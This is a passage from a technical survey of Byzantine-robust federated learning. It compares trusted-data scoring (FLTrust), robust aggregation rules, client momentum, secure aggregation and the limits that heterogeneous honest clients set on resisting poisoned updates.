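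In a test on handwritten digits, training on the server's 100 records alone gave an error of 21%, while FLTrust's error stayed at 5% to 6% under attack. The clients therefore contributed a lot of useful information even though some of them were malicious. Counting the server's own update as one more fully trusted client let the adaptive attack raise the error to 94%. Cao and colleagues attribute this variant's weakness to the small size of the server's dataset.

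FLTrust also worked beyond the one-half limit. On the digits, it withstood standard attacks with up to 90% of the clients malicious. Against the adaptive attack, it tolerated from about 40% to over 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset.

### Independent tests

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, evaluated FLTrust on network intrusion detection, where a model classifies traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. They used ten clients with dissimilar data, usually two of them malicious, and a root set of at least 1,024 records that did not overlap with the clients' data. The malicious clients reversed their updates and planted a backdoor meant to make the model label an attack as harmless when some input features were changed in a fixed way. Each result is an average over six runs.

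FLTrust preserved general accuracy well. On one dataset, it scored 0.63 on macro-F1, a measure that counts rare and common classes equally, compared with 0.30 for plain averaging. But it did little against a strong backdoor on that dataset, which worked 93% of the time with FLTrust and 95% with plain averaging. On another dataset, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from almost 100% to 59%.

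When the trigger made a small change to the features, the backdoor succeeded 23% of the time under FLTrust and 40% under plain averaging. When the change was four times as large, the backdoor almost always succeeded under both.

These results look very different from those of Cao and colleagues, who measured backdoor success of at most 3% for FLTrust. One likely reason is that their attackers multiplied the poisoned updates by the number of clients, which the rescaling step undoes. A backdoored client that also learns the main task can send an update of normal length in a mostly normal direction. The server's clean root data contain no triggers, so they provide little basis for giving that update a low weight. Tusar and Sazid tested a rival method that also scores clients on clean data. They found that letting the server check for the attacker's exact trigger, which a real server would not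 know, cut the success rate from 49% to 12%.

Tusar and Sazid propose that rival method themselves, and they trained small networks for only three to five rounds, so their figures may not carry over to longer training. *ATR-Bench* (2025) reports worse results for FLTrust, but they are harder to interpret. On handwritten digits, FLTrust's accuracy was around 70% in some settings and 11.35% in several others, which is exactly what a model would score by labelling every test image as a 1. Such erratic results may reflect failed training runs as much as successful attacks.

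### When the trusted data are biased or too few

Trusted data may be free of poison but still unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues cite Google, which had employees type on its Gboard phone keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. Employees may not write like other users.

Suppose the reference set differs from the true population by b. Honest sources then also differ from the reference set by b, apart from sampling error. A poisoned source can be equally close to the reference set on the other side, which puts it up to 2b from the truth. If half the sources are poisoned this way, the reference set lies midway between the two groups and can't be used to tell which is honest. An adversary who knows the reference set's bias can also imitate it, so that the poisoned sources match the reference set more closely than the honest ones do.

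Cao and colleagues measured the effect on FLTrust by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. The table shows the error rates for three ten-class datasets, where a share of 10% means no bias. The second figure in each cell is the highest error under any of their untargeted attacks, with a fifth of the clients malicious.

| Share from one class | Digits (similar clients) | Fashion pictures | CIFAR-10 |
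|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% / 4% | 11% / 14% | 18% / 20% |
| 40% | 4% / 8% | 12% / 16% | 18% / 27% |
| 60% | 5% / 89% | 15% / 90% | 21% / 68% |
| 80% | 5% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

A moderate bias did little harm, but at 60% the defence failed under attack on all three datasets, even though the error without an attack had barely risen. An operator who tests the system only with honest clients would therefore miss the problem.

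The number of trusted records needed is less clear. Cao and colleagues tried 50 to 500 on the digits and found that 100 were enough, with only slight gains beyond that. Konstantinov and Lampert used 100 reviews with 25 features each and 500 pictures with 100 features each, which is four to five records per feature. They left the general question open. If the reference set is small compared with the complexity of the model class, some model will fit chance patterns in it and do much worse on any other data. Honest sources then have large discrepancies too, and the weights can no longer distinguish them from poisoned ones.

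Trusted data must also be free of poison, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail otherwise. They warn against collecting the trusted data from the internet and mention the risk of a malicious insider. Since FLTrust needs only about 100 trusted records, they recommend that the operator create and label the records itself.

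## Robust averaging of client updates

A server without trusted data can still compare the clients' updates with each other and combine them with a robust aggregation rule instead of the mean, which a single Byzantine client can move anywhere. To shift the mean of N updates by some vector, the client only has to add N times that vector to its own update.

### Five replacements for the mean

Let g₁, …, g_N be the updates that the server receives in one round. Each is a vector with p coordinates, one for each parameter of the model.

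The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. Coordinate j of the result is

median([g₁]ⱼ, …, [g_N]ⱼ).

The trimmed mean also goes through the parameters one at a time. For each one, it drops the βN largest and the βN smallest values and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)N. The server chooses β, which should be at least α.

Krum returns one of the updates that the clients sent. It gives client i the score

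Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the N − αN − 2 other updates closest to gᵢ,

and picks the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

The geometric median of the client updates gᵢ is the vector v that minimizes Σᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean instead. Because the distances are not squared, each update pulls on v with the same force, however far away it is.

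Centered clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a reference point v, usually the result of the previous round, and shortens each update's difference from v to a length of at most τ before averaging:

v_new = v + (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

The server can repeat this step, though one step per round was often enough in the experiments. The computation per step grows in proportion to N, while Krum has to compare every pair of clients.

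Suppose seven clients train a model with one parameter. Five honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04, and two attackers each send −20.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −4.97 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean (two values dropped at each end) | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 |
| Centered clipping (τ = 0.5, starting from 1.0) | 0.89 after one step, 0.84 in the end |

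With a single parameter, the two medians are the same. Krum gives each attacker a score of about 878, because an attacker has only one close neighbour, and gives the two clients at 1.0 a score of 0.02. Centered clipping treats each attacker as a client exactly 0.5 below the reference point, so the two attackers still lower the result.

The attackers gain little by sending extreme values, so a careful attacker stays near the honest ones. If both attackers sent 0.85 instead of −20, the median and the trimmed mean would not change. Krum's choice would get worse, moving from 1.0 to 0.9, because the lowest honest update would then have two close neighbours.

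### How far each rule can stray

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, compare the rules by a single number, the robustness coefficient κ. Write ḡ for the mean of the honest updates. A rule R has coefficient κ if, whatever the Byzantine clients send,

‖R(g₁, …, g_N) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest clients).

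The plain mean has no finite κ once there is one Byzantine client. The table evaluates their formulas at four poisoned fractions.

| Rule | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6 | 6.3 | 8 | 18 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0.35 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Centered clipping | 0 | 0.35 | 4.0 | 79 |

These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that Krum beats the others at α = 0.4. The figures for centered clipping also assume a value of τ that depends on the honest clients' variance and on the distance from v to their mean, neither of which the server knows.

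The first column matters most in everyday use. With no attackers, the trimmed mean drops nothing and centered clipping clips nothing, so both return the honest mean. The medians and Krum can return a different result even when there are no attackers.

### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

A bound for one round does not say how good the final model will be. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked this out for gradient descent. In their setting, each of N clients holds m samples from the same distribution D and computes a gradient on all of them in every round. A fraction α of the clients is Byzantine and knows everything. If the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is of order

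α/√m + 1/√(Nm) + 1/m for the coordinate-wise median,

α/√m + 1/√(Nm) for the trimmed mean with β proportional to α.

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat α/√m + √(p/(Nm)), however much the clients communicate. The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible dependence on α, N and m, and so does the median if m is at least of order N.

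The term α/√m comes from the spread of the honest gradients, which is of order 1/√m. If 20% of the clients send very low values, the overall median falls at the 37.5th percentile of the honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, that is 0.32 standard deviations below their mean.

The median's extra term, 1/m, arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and gradients averaged over few samples are often skewed. With a million phones, m = 30 samples on each and α = 0.01, the poison term is about 0.002 and the sampling term about 0.0002, but 1/m is about 0.033, so skewness could do far more harm than the attackers. The trimmed mean avoids this term but needs gradients with lighter tails and a known upper limit on α.

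For strongly convex losses, the trimmed mean's rate has the same two terms as the excess risk of Konstantinov and colleagues' filter against a fixed-set adversary, but it bounds the distance to the best parameters. If the losses are also smooth, excess risk grows with the square of that distance, so the trimmed mean's excess risk is about α²/m + 1/(Nm), much smaller than the filter's rate. This does not contradict the lower bound of order α/√m for noisy classification, because that bound counts wrong predictions, and their number is not a convex function of the parameters. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Yin and colleagues bound the excess risk directly, and the two rates match.

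The filter does not require convexity, but it does require whole datasets and exact solutions to many training problems. Robust gradient descent uses one vector per client in each round and tolerates clients that send updates no dataset could produce.

Its guarantees weaken quickly as models grow. The theorem for the median requires

α + √(p log(1 + NmL̂D)/((1 − α)N)) + 0.47 S/√m < ½,

where S bounds the skewness, L̂ measures the smoothness of the loss, and D is here the diameter of the parameter space. For a logistic regression on 22 measurements (p = 23), with α = 0.2, m = 1,000 and L̂D = 1, this takes about 4,900 clients even if S is zero. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound contains a factor of p, which makes it useless for a neural network with 100,000 parameters.

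Some of this weakness comes from the rules themselves, which allow a small error in every coordinate. Across p coordinates, these errors add up to a vector about √p times as long as each one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers gradients with a bounded covariance matrix, a weaker condition than Yin and colleagues impose. Under this condition, the error of any coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean can be √p times that of the best estimators, or about 316 times for 100,000 parameters. Estimators from high-dimensional statistics avoid this factor, but Karimireddy and colleagues object that the ones they reviewed take time proportional to p² in each round.

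### Errors when every client is honest

The medians and Krum can also fail with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. In another example, the gradients follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding more clients does not remove this gap of about 0.24.

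Real training data can have the same effect. Karimireddy and colleagues took handwritten digits and made each class half as common as the one before, so that the two most common classes made up 75% of the data. They shuffled the data across 16 honest clients, each of which computed its gradient on one example at a time. Most gradients in any round then came from the two common classes, and the coordinate-wise and geometric medians treated the rest as outliers. Models trained with either median reached only 75% accuracy because they learned only two of the ten classes. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

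All the clients drew from the same distribution, so differences between them did not cause the failure. Larger batches would help, because the average of many examples has a more symmetric distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, but warn against them for small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks.

### Small biases that add up

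An attack that shifts the result only slightly in each round can still ruin a model. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, 20 honest clients take part, and the attackers bias the aggregate by 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the bias moves a parameter by 0.002 per round. Over 1,000 rounds on a flat stretch of the loss, the bias moves the parameter by 2, while the random errors of the honest clients mostly cancel and move it by about 0.07.

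On a curved loss, the drift stops once the true gradient balances the bias. If the bias is b and the curvature is μ, the parameter settles b/μ away from the best value, which adds b²/(2μ) to the loss. Lower learning rates and longer training don't remove this error.

No aggregation rule that looks at each round in isolation can be accurate in every case. Suppose that 96 of 100 clients send 0 and four send 5. The four may be attackers, in which case the true gradient is 0. But all the clients could also be honest, with the gradient on a random batch being 5 with a probability of 4% and 0 otherwise, for instance because a few rare examples have a large effect. The true gradient is then 0.2. The mean of the updates is 0.2, which is wrong in the first case, and the median is 0, which is wrong in the second. Any other rule is also off by at least 0.1 in one of the cases, because the server receives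 the same numbers in both.

Karimireddy and colleagues formalized this in a theorem about permutation-invariant algorithms, whose output stays the same when the clients' names are reshuffled in every round. All the standard rules have this property when the server applies them to each round's gradients separately. For any such algorithm, there is a problem with gradient variance σ² and loss curvature μ on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least order ασ²/μ, however many rounds the training lasts.

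Tracking clients across rounds shows whether the four that sent 5 in the example are attackers. Different clients send 5 in different rounds if everyone is honest, whereas the same four keep sending it if they are attackers. A rule that doesn't keep client names from one round to the next can't use this difference, even though it receives every update separately.

### Client momentum

Momentum gives the server access to each client's history at little cost. Every honest client keeps a running average of its gradients,

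uᵢ ← (1 − b)gᵢ + b uᵢ, with b between 0 and 1,

and sends uᵢ instead of gᵢ. With b = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. The server applies a robust rule to the running averages and takes a step in the resulting direction.

In the example with 100 clients, let b = 0.99. If everyone is honest, the running averages settle near the true gradient of 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and even the median now gives nearly the right answer. If four clients are attackers that always send 5, the other 96 stay at 0 and the four stand out. Attackers can still pass as honest clients, but only within a range of a few hundredths.

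Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this works for any rule whose squared error in a single round is at most proportional to α times the honest variance. After T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is of order

σ√((1/N + α)/T),

which goes to zero as training continues. The proof covers non-convex losses. It assumes that all honest clients draw fresh, independent batches from the same distribution and that the set of Byzantine clients never changes. If the adversary could take over different clients in each round, the names would carry no information and the earlier lower bound would apply to every algorithm.

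An earlier analysis showed that centered clipping meets the single-round condition for α up to 0.1, but with a constant of 4,000. At α = 0.1, this allows a squared error 800 times the honest variance. Wang and colleagues later reduced that factor to 1, given the ideal τ, and extended the guarantee to any α below one half.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which five were malicious in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every rule, especially against attacks that build up over many rounds, and centered clipping did best in almost all cases.

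Momentum averages out the randomness of batches, but not the peculiarities of a client's dataset, which are the same in every round. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues therefore still holds when each client has a fixed set of m samples. Momentum also works only if clients take part often. If a server draws 500 of 50,000 phones per round, each phone takes part about once in 100 rounds, and its running average is out of date because the model has changed since the phone last took part.

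Centered clipping itself adds bias. In the seven-client example, it gives 0.84, while the honest mean is 1.04. Wang and colleagues showed that this bias compounds over rounds and grows with the poisoned fraction and the spread of the honest updates. They propose ignoring updates further than τ from the reference point instead of shortening them, which gives exactly 1.04 in the example. But this result depends on the starting point. A server that starts from the overall mean of −4.97 with τ = 0.5 would find no updates within range and never move, so τ has to start large and shrink as the estimate improves. Ignoring distant updates also gives no protection against attackers who stay within range.

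### Measured attacks

Even a crude attack can noticeably lower a model's accuracy when client updates are combined by taking their mean. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits with 40 clients, two of which mislabelled all their digits. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

Stronger attacks usually assume that the malicious clients share information and coordinate their updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, tested attackers that work alone. Each one knows only its own data and the models the server sends out. It uses these to estimate how much variation the server will accept, then pushes the model about that far away from what it should learn.

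The first column of their results table gives the accuracy without an attack, and the others give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, so a high figure means a weak defence. The table below uses these losses to show accuracy before and after the attack for the stronger of their two variants. One fifth of the clients were malicious, and all clients took part in every round.

| Rule | Digits (MNIST), 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 50 clients | Phone motion data (HAR), 30 clients | Shopping records (Purchase-100), 100 clients |
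|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95% → 14% | 87% → 10% | 97% → 37% | 75% → 7% |
| Median | 95% → 82% | 82% → 56% | 94% → 82% | 72% → 36% |
| Trimmed mean | 95% → 80% | 80% → 29% | 97% → 81% | 74% → 30% |
| Multi-Krum | 95% → 82% | 82% → 60% | 96% → 86% | 75% → 57% |
| Clipping and clustering | 94% → 14% | 81% → 18% | 97% → 53% | 75% → 6% |
| FLTrust | 95% → 88% | 80% → 71% | 96% → 94% | 74% → 65% |

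The classic rules helped considerably but left accuracy far below its original level on the two harder datasets. FLTrust did best on all four, but it requires a trusted dataset.

Clipping and clustering shortens long updates, sorts them into two clusters and averages the larger one. On three of the datasets, it was hardly better than plain averaging. Three other defences that filter out suspicious updates also left accuracy at about 14% on the digits. Mouri and colleagues explain that such defences remove outliers and average the remaining updates. An attacker's update that does not look like an outlier keeps its full weight. The median limits each client's influence whether or not the client looks suspicious.

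Mouri and colleagues conclude that their attack, XFED, beats earlier ones in almost all cases, but their results include clear exceptions. On CIFAR-10, XFED lowered accuracy under median aggregation by 26 points, while a rival attack, PoisonedFL, lowered it by 38 points, to 44%. A defence's worst result across several attacks is therefore a better guide to its robustness than its result against the newest one.

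The performance of Multi-Krum, which they recommend if there is no trusted dataset and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious, can also depend heavily on the setting. On the shopping records, it lost 17 points when every client took part in every round, but 40 points in a larger simulation in which the server drew a random 1% of clients each round.

A more recent comparison suggests good rules can be hard to tell apart on standard tests. Shome and Eiers (2026) compared their own rule, CRAFT, with six others in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*. Nine of 25 clients were malicious, and the tests covered six attacks on each of three datasets. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best rule in the other 11.

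CRAFT compresses and decompresses each update and measures the effects, such as the size of the error and of the compressed file. It gives less weight to clients whose measurements differ from those of the majority, then takes a weighted median. In its tests, the honest clients all had similar data, and the attacks aimed only to lower general accuracy. Shome and Eiers accept that weak perturbations may go unnoticed, because these are less likely to affect the model much. That is true of a single round, but the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues concerns weak perturbations repeated over many rounds.

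Both of these comparisons come from papers that propose a new method, so the choice of rivals and settings may favour it.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Some experiments make 20% or 36% of clients malicious, but it is unclear who could control so many. In a network of a million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 200,000 to reach 20%. According to Mouri and colleagues, Shejwalkar and others argued in the 2022 study *Back to the Drawing Board* that coordinated attacks on production systems were impractical, because coordination is costly and risks detection, and that plain averaging was enough to protect such systems.

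Mouri and colleagues disagree. Their attackers need no coordination, so malware spread through infected apps or software updates could poison a model without further instructions. On the digits, their attack defeated five of the defences when only 5% of the clients were malicious, a level at which the earlier attacks failed.

This weakens the argument that attackers would have to coordinate, but not the argument that they would have to control many devices. Five percent of a million phones is 50,000 devices. Most of the XFED experiments also simulate small networks in which every client takes part in every round, as a group of hospitals would. Mouri and colleagues say that breaking into several such organizations is extremely difficult.

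When a very small fraction α of clients is malicious, the server can greatly limit the damage by shortening every update to a length of at most τ before averaging. The malicious updates then contribute at most ατ to the average, or τ/1,000 per round if one client in 1,000 is malicious. Without a limit on length, one client can destroy the model, so plain averaging is safe only if every client is honest or something else limits what a client can send.

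The poisoned fraction in a given round can also be much higher than in the whole population. Suppose the server draws ten clients at random from a population with 20% malicious clients. In about a third of rounds, at least three of the ten will be malicious, which is more than a trimmed mean with β = 0.2 allows for. In about one round in 30, at least half will be malicious, and any rule that relies on an honest majority will fail. Drawing several hundred clients per round makes a malicious majority practically impossible.

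Attackers can cause similar swings on purpose. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, consider clients that send honest updates in some rounds and poisoned ones in others. A rule with a fixed limit then removes too many honest updates when few are poisoned and too few poisoned updates when many are. Their method groups similar updates and uses a few clients known to be honest to decide which group to trust. It needs at least two such clients, which is a weaker requirement than a trusted dataset, but a server that doesn't know whether any of its clients are honest can't meet it.

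### When the server sees only the sum

Many systems hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal information about the client's data. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random vectors cancel in the total, so the server can compute the sum but cannot read any single update. It therefore can't compute a median or a Krum score, or identify which client caused a strange result.

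Karimireddy and colleagues point out that centered clipping is compatible with secure aggregation. The server announces the reference point v, each client clips its own difference from v, and the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences to perform a single step of the rule. However, a Byzantine client can skip the clipping without the server detecting it. Each client must therefore prove cryptographically that its hidden update is short enough, which requires extra computation and communication in every round. Even with these proofs, the server gets only the protection of clipping, along with its bias.

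Another option is to split the clients into groups, compute a secure sum within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This lowers the tolerance for attackers, since one attacker is enough to spoil a group's average. Wang and colleagues describe the effect for bucketing, which also averages updates in small random groups, though not for privacy. In the worst case, a rule that tolerates up to 50% malicious clients tolerates only 25% with groups of two and 5% with groups of ten. If the groups of ten are random, some attackers will share a group, so it takes about 7% malicious clients to spoil half the groups on average. Larger groups protect privacy better but lower the tolerance further.

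### Fake clients

All these rules count clients, so they protect the model only if an attacker cannot create clients at will. If there are 16 honest hospitals, an attacker who can register 16 fake ones controls half the clients without breaking into anything. In a network of phones, an attacker can simulate many phones on a few computers at relatively low cost.

PoisonedFL and MPAF, another attack in the XFED comparison, work this way. When fake clients made up 20% of the network, each attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on the digits from 95% to about 10%. With the median, accuracy fell by only 8 points under PoisonedFL and 5 under MPAF. But the experimenters chose the 20% share, and using a median doesn't prevent an attacker from adding more fake clients.

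Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. This is easy for 21 hospitals, but for millions of phones it requires checks that cost money, deter some honest users and link people to their updates. Registration also rules out the anonymous uploads that McMahan and colleagues proposed for privacy. Momentum also requires lasting identities, because it depends on each client's history.

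A server can also look for fake clients by comparing the updates it receives. FoolsGold, a defence from 2018, gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar, on the assumption that they are under common control. In the XFED experiments, it limited the damage from fake clients to about 3 or 4 points on the digits and the shopping records, but on CIFAR-10 the MPAF attack still caused a 52-point loss. FoolsGold can also penalize honest clients with similar data, and an attacker who runs all the fake clients can make their updates differ.

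## When honest sources differ

Suppose five honest clients send updates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, perhaps because the fifth is a children's hospital and the others treat adults. The mean is 2, which is the right answer if all five clients count equally. The median, the geometric median, Krum and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end all return 0, so the children's hospital's honest update has no effect on the result.

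Momentum helps when rare gradients come from different clients in different rounds, but here the same client sends 10 every time, so its history looks exactly like a persistent attacker's. Collecting more records at each hospital doesn't help either, because the fifth hospital's patients really are different.

A better rule cannot solve the problem. Suppose the server knows that exactly one of the five clients is malicious. The honest mean is 0 if that client sent 10, and 2.5 if it sent 0. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any answer is off by at least 1.25 in one of them.

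The same argument works for any poisoned fraction α below one half. Let a fraction α of the clients send z and the rest send 0. The honest mean is 0 in one case and qz in the other, with q = α/(1 − α), so the squared error is at least q²z²/4 in one of them. In the second case, the honest updates have a variance of q(1 − q)z². The squared error can therefore be as large as

¼ · α/(1 − 2α) · (variance of the honest updates),

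whatever the server does. At α = 0.2, this is a twelfth of the variance. If all honest clients draw from the same distribution, the variance between their full gradients shrinks as m grows, and the floor shrinks with it. If their distributions differ, the floor stays.

### One shared model or one for each source

Whole datasets can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose only hospitals 19 and 20 treat a certain tropical disease. One reports that all these patients died and the other that they all survived, and one of the two is malicious. A shared model has to predict one outcome, so it may be wrong about every such patient at the honest hospital. A learner that returns a separate model for each hospital can fit each model to that hospital's own records. The honest hospital then gets a correct model, and the malicious hospital's model doesn't need to be accurate.

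Qiao's 2018 paper established this contrast for the general case where sources have different inputs but share one correct labelling. Konstantinov and colleagues summarize the result as showing that a learner can robustly learn a separate model for each source, but not a single model for all of them.

A shared model can do as badly as one trained on merged data. Suppose each of 16 honest hospitals treats a kind of patient that no other honest hospital sees, and each of four malicious hospitals copies one honest dataset and reverses the outcomes. The learner finds four contradictory pairs and can't tell which dataset in each pair is genuine. With fixed predictions, the learner may be wrong about every patient at four of the 16 honest hospitals, for an average error of 25%. This equals α/(1 − α), the limit for merging, and more records per hospital don't lower the error. The pairwise filter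 can bring the error below that limit only when honest datasets resemble each other.

In 2019, Mahloujifar and others studied what an attacker can do when sources have different distributions. They considered any bad property of the learned model, such as an error on one chosen patient. According to Konstantinov and colleagues, Mahloujifar's group proved that an attacker can raise the probability of such a property by at least an amount proportional to the fraction of sources it manipulates.

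### A measure of heterogeneity

Let Fᵢ(θ) be the average loss of client i, as before, and let F_H(θ) be the mean of these losses over the k honest clients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe heterogeneity by two numbers, G and B, such that at every θ

(1/k) Σᵢ ‖∇Fᵢ(θ) − ∇F_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F_H(θ)‖², summed over the honest clients.

G limits the disagreement at the best honest model, where ∇F_H is zero, and B limits how fast the disagreement grows away from that point.

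Most earlier work on Byzantine clients set B to zero, which excludes even simple linear regression. Suppose one client holds the single record x = 1, y = 0, another holds x = 0, y = 1, and the loss is ½(θx − y)². Their gradients are θ and 0. The variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. With B = 1, the condition holds even for G = 0, because the square of the average gradient is also θ²/4.

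### A breakdown point below one half

The breakdown point is the poisoned fraction at which no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error. When honest clients satisfy the condition above, Allouah and colleagues prove that it is

1/(2 + B²).

This is one half for B = 0, one third for B² = 1 and one quarter for B² = 2. Below the breakdown point, there is still an error floor. For losses F_H that are strongly convex with curvature at least μ, no algorithm can guarantee an excess honest loss below

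(1/(8μ)) · α/(1 − (2 + B²)α) · G².

At α = 0.19, the middle factor is 0.31 for B = 0 and 3.8 for B² = 3.

A simplified version of their construction shows why an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose four of 20 hospitals are malicious, and only four of the 16 honest ones use a certain drug. The model has a parameter θ for the drug's effect. Each honest hospital that uses the drug has the loss aθ²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0. The other 12 honest hospitals have no relevant patients, so their losses do not depend on θ. The four malicious hospitals imitate hospitals that use the drug and have the loss a(θ − z)²/2, which is smallest at θ = z.

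A large majority of the hospitals are honest, but only four of the honest ones have any evidence about this parameter, and four malicious hospitals contradict them. The data don't determine whether the best value is 0 or z, and the adversary can put z as far from 0 as it likes. The average honest gradient is aθ/4, and the variance of the honest gradients is 3a²θ²/16. The variance is three times the square of the average, so B² = 3 and the breakdown point is 1/5, which equals the share of malicious hospitals.

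Robust gradient descent comes close to these limits. If the aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ and κB² is below 1, the excess honest loss after enough rounds is at most

κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)).

No rule can have a κ below α/(1 − 2α). A rule with exactly this κ would have the best possible breakdown point and an error within a constant factor of the floor, but Allouah and colleagues know of none. At α = 0.2, the minimum κ is 0.33, while the bound for the trimmed mean is 2.7, so this guarantee covers the trimmed mean only if B² is below 0.375.

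In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their gradients. The researchers trained a logistic regression with four robust rules, each combined with the mixing step described below. All four consistently failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. A breakdown at one quarter would fit B² = 2, but the researchers could only estimate B roughly. The failure of four rules under one attack also doesn't prove that every algorithm would fail.

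### Averaging before the robust rule

Part of the error comes from the rule rather than the problem itself. The median's bound on κ stays at about 4 even when α is close to zero, so its guaranteed error is of order G², while the floor is of order αG². Two methods close this gap by averaging some of the updates before the server applies the rule.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proposed bucketing for use when honest clients' data differ. It averages updates in small random groups before applying a robust aggregation rule such as the median. Suppose 16 of 20 honest clients send 0 and the other four send 10. The mean is 2, but the median is 0. If the clients are first split into random groups of five, the median of the four group averages is also 2 in 87% of possible groupings. Averaging makes the inputs to the rule more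 alike, so the rule ignores less of what honest clients send, but it also tolerates fewer attackers.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses nearest-neighbour mixing instead of the random grouping. The server replaces each update with the average of the (1 − α)N updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the rule. With α = 0.2, the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2.5. Their variance falls from 16 to 1, but the median is still 0.

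Any rule with a finite κ at α = 0.2 has to return 0 here, because the four clients that sent 0 could be the honest ones. The honest variance would then be zero, and the definition of κ would allow no error. Mixing therefore can't restore the influence of a client that the server has to treat as a possible attacker.

What mixing can reduce is the error that a rule adds to the floor. If a rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

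8α/(1 − α) · (κ + 1).

For small α, this is of order α, so the error of the median, the geometric median or Krum falls from order G² to order αG², the same order as the floor. With bucketing, this reduction holds only on average over the random groupings.

Because of the constant, however, mixing does not always lower the bound. For the median, mixing lowers it from 4.5 to 2.3 at α = 0.05 but raises it from 7.1 to 16 at α = 0.2. Wang and colleagues show that mixing improves the bound when α < κ/(8 + 9κ), which is never more than one ninth.

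Experiments suggest that mixing helps well beyond that point. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits spread very unevenly across 17 clients, four of them Byzantine (α ≈ 0.24). Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
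| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Every aggregation rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, but mixing did not give the best result under every attack. Against one attack, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy alone and 81% with mixing. These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they overstate the performance of a method whose accuracy later collapses.

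Mixing compares every pair of updates, so, unlike bucketing, it does not work with secure aggregation.

### When the plain mean is as good as any rule

Robust rules guard against any update a client might send, but many attackers are much more limited. In label poisoning, some or all of a client's labels are wrong, but its inputs are correct and it follows the protocol. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of email users who mark spam as legitimate to disrupt the training of a spam filter. They prove that if the honest clients differ enough, no algorithm can beat the plain mean by more than a constant factor against such attacks.

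The proof relies on two distances, which must hold at every θ:

- The gradient of each honest client lies within ξ of the honest average ∇F_H.
- The gradient of each poisoned client lies within A of ∇F_H.

Peng and colleagues also assume that F_H is smooth and bounded below, and that the gradients of single records within a client have bounded variance.

With full gradients, the argument for the mean takes only a few lines. The mean over all N clients is

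(1 − α)∇F_H + α · (mean of the poisoned gradients),

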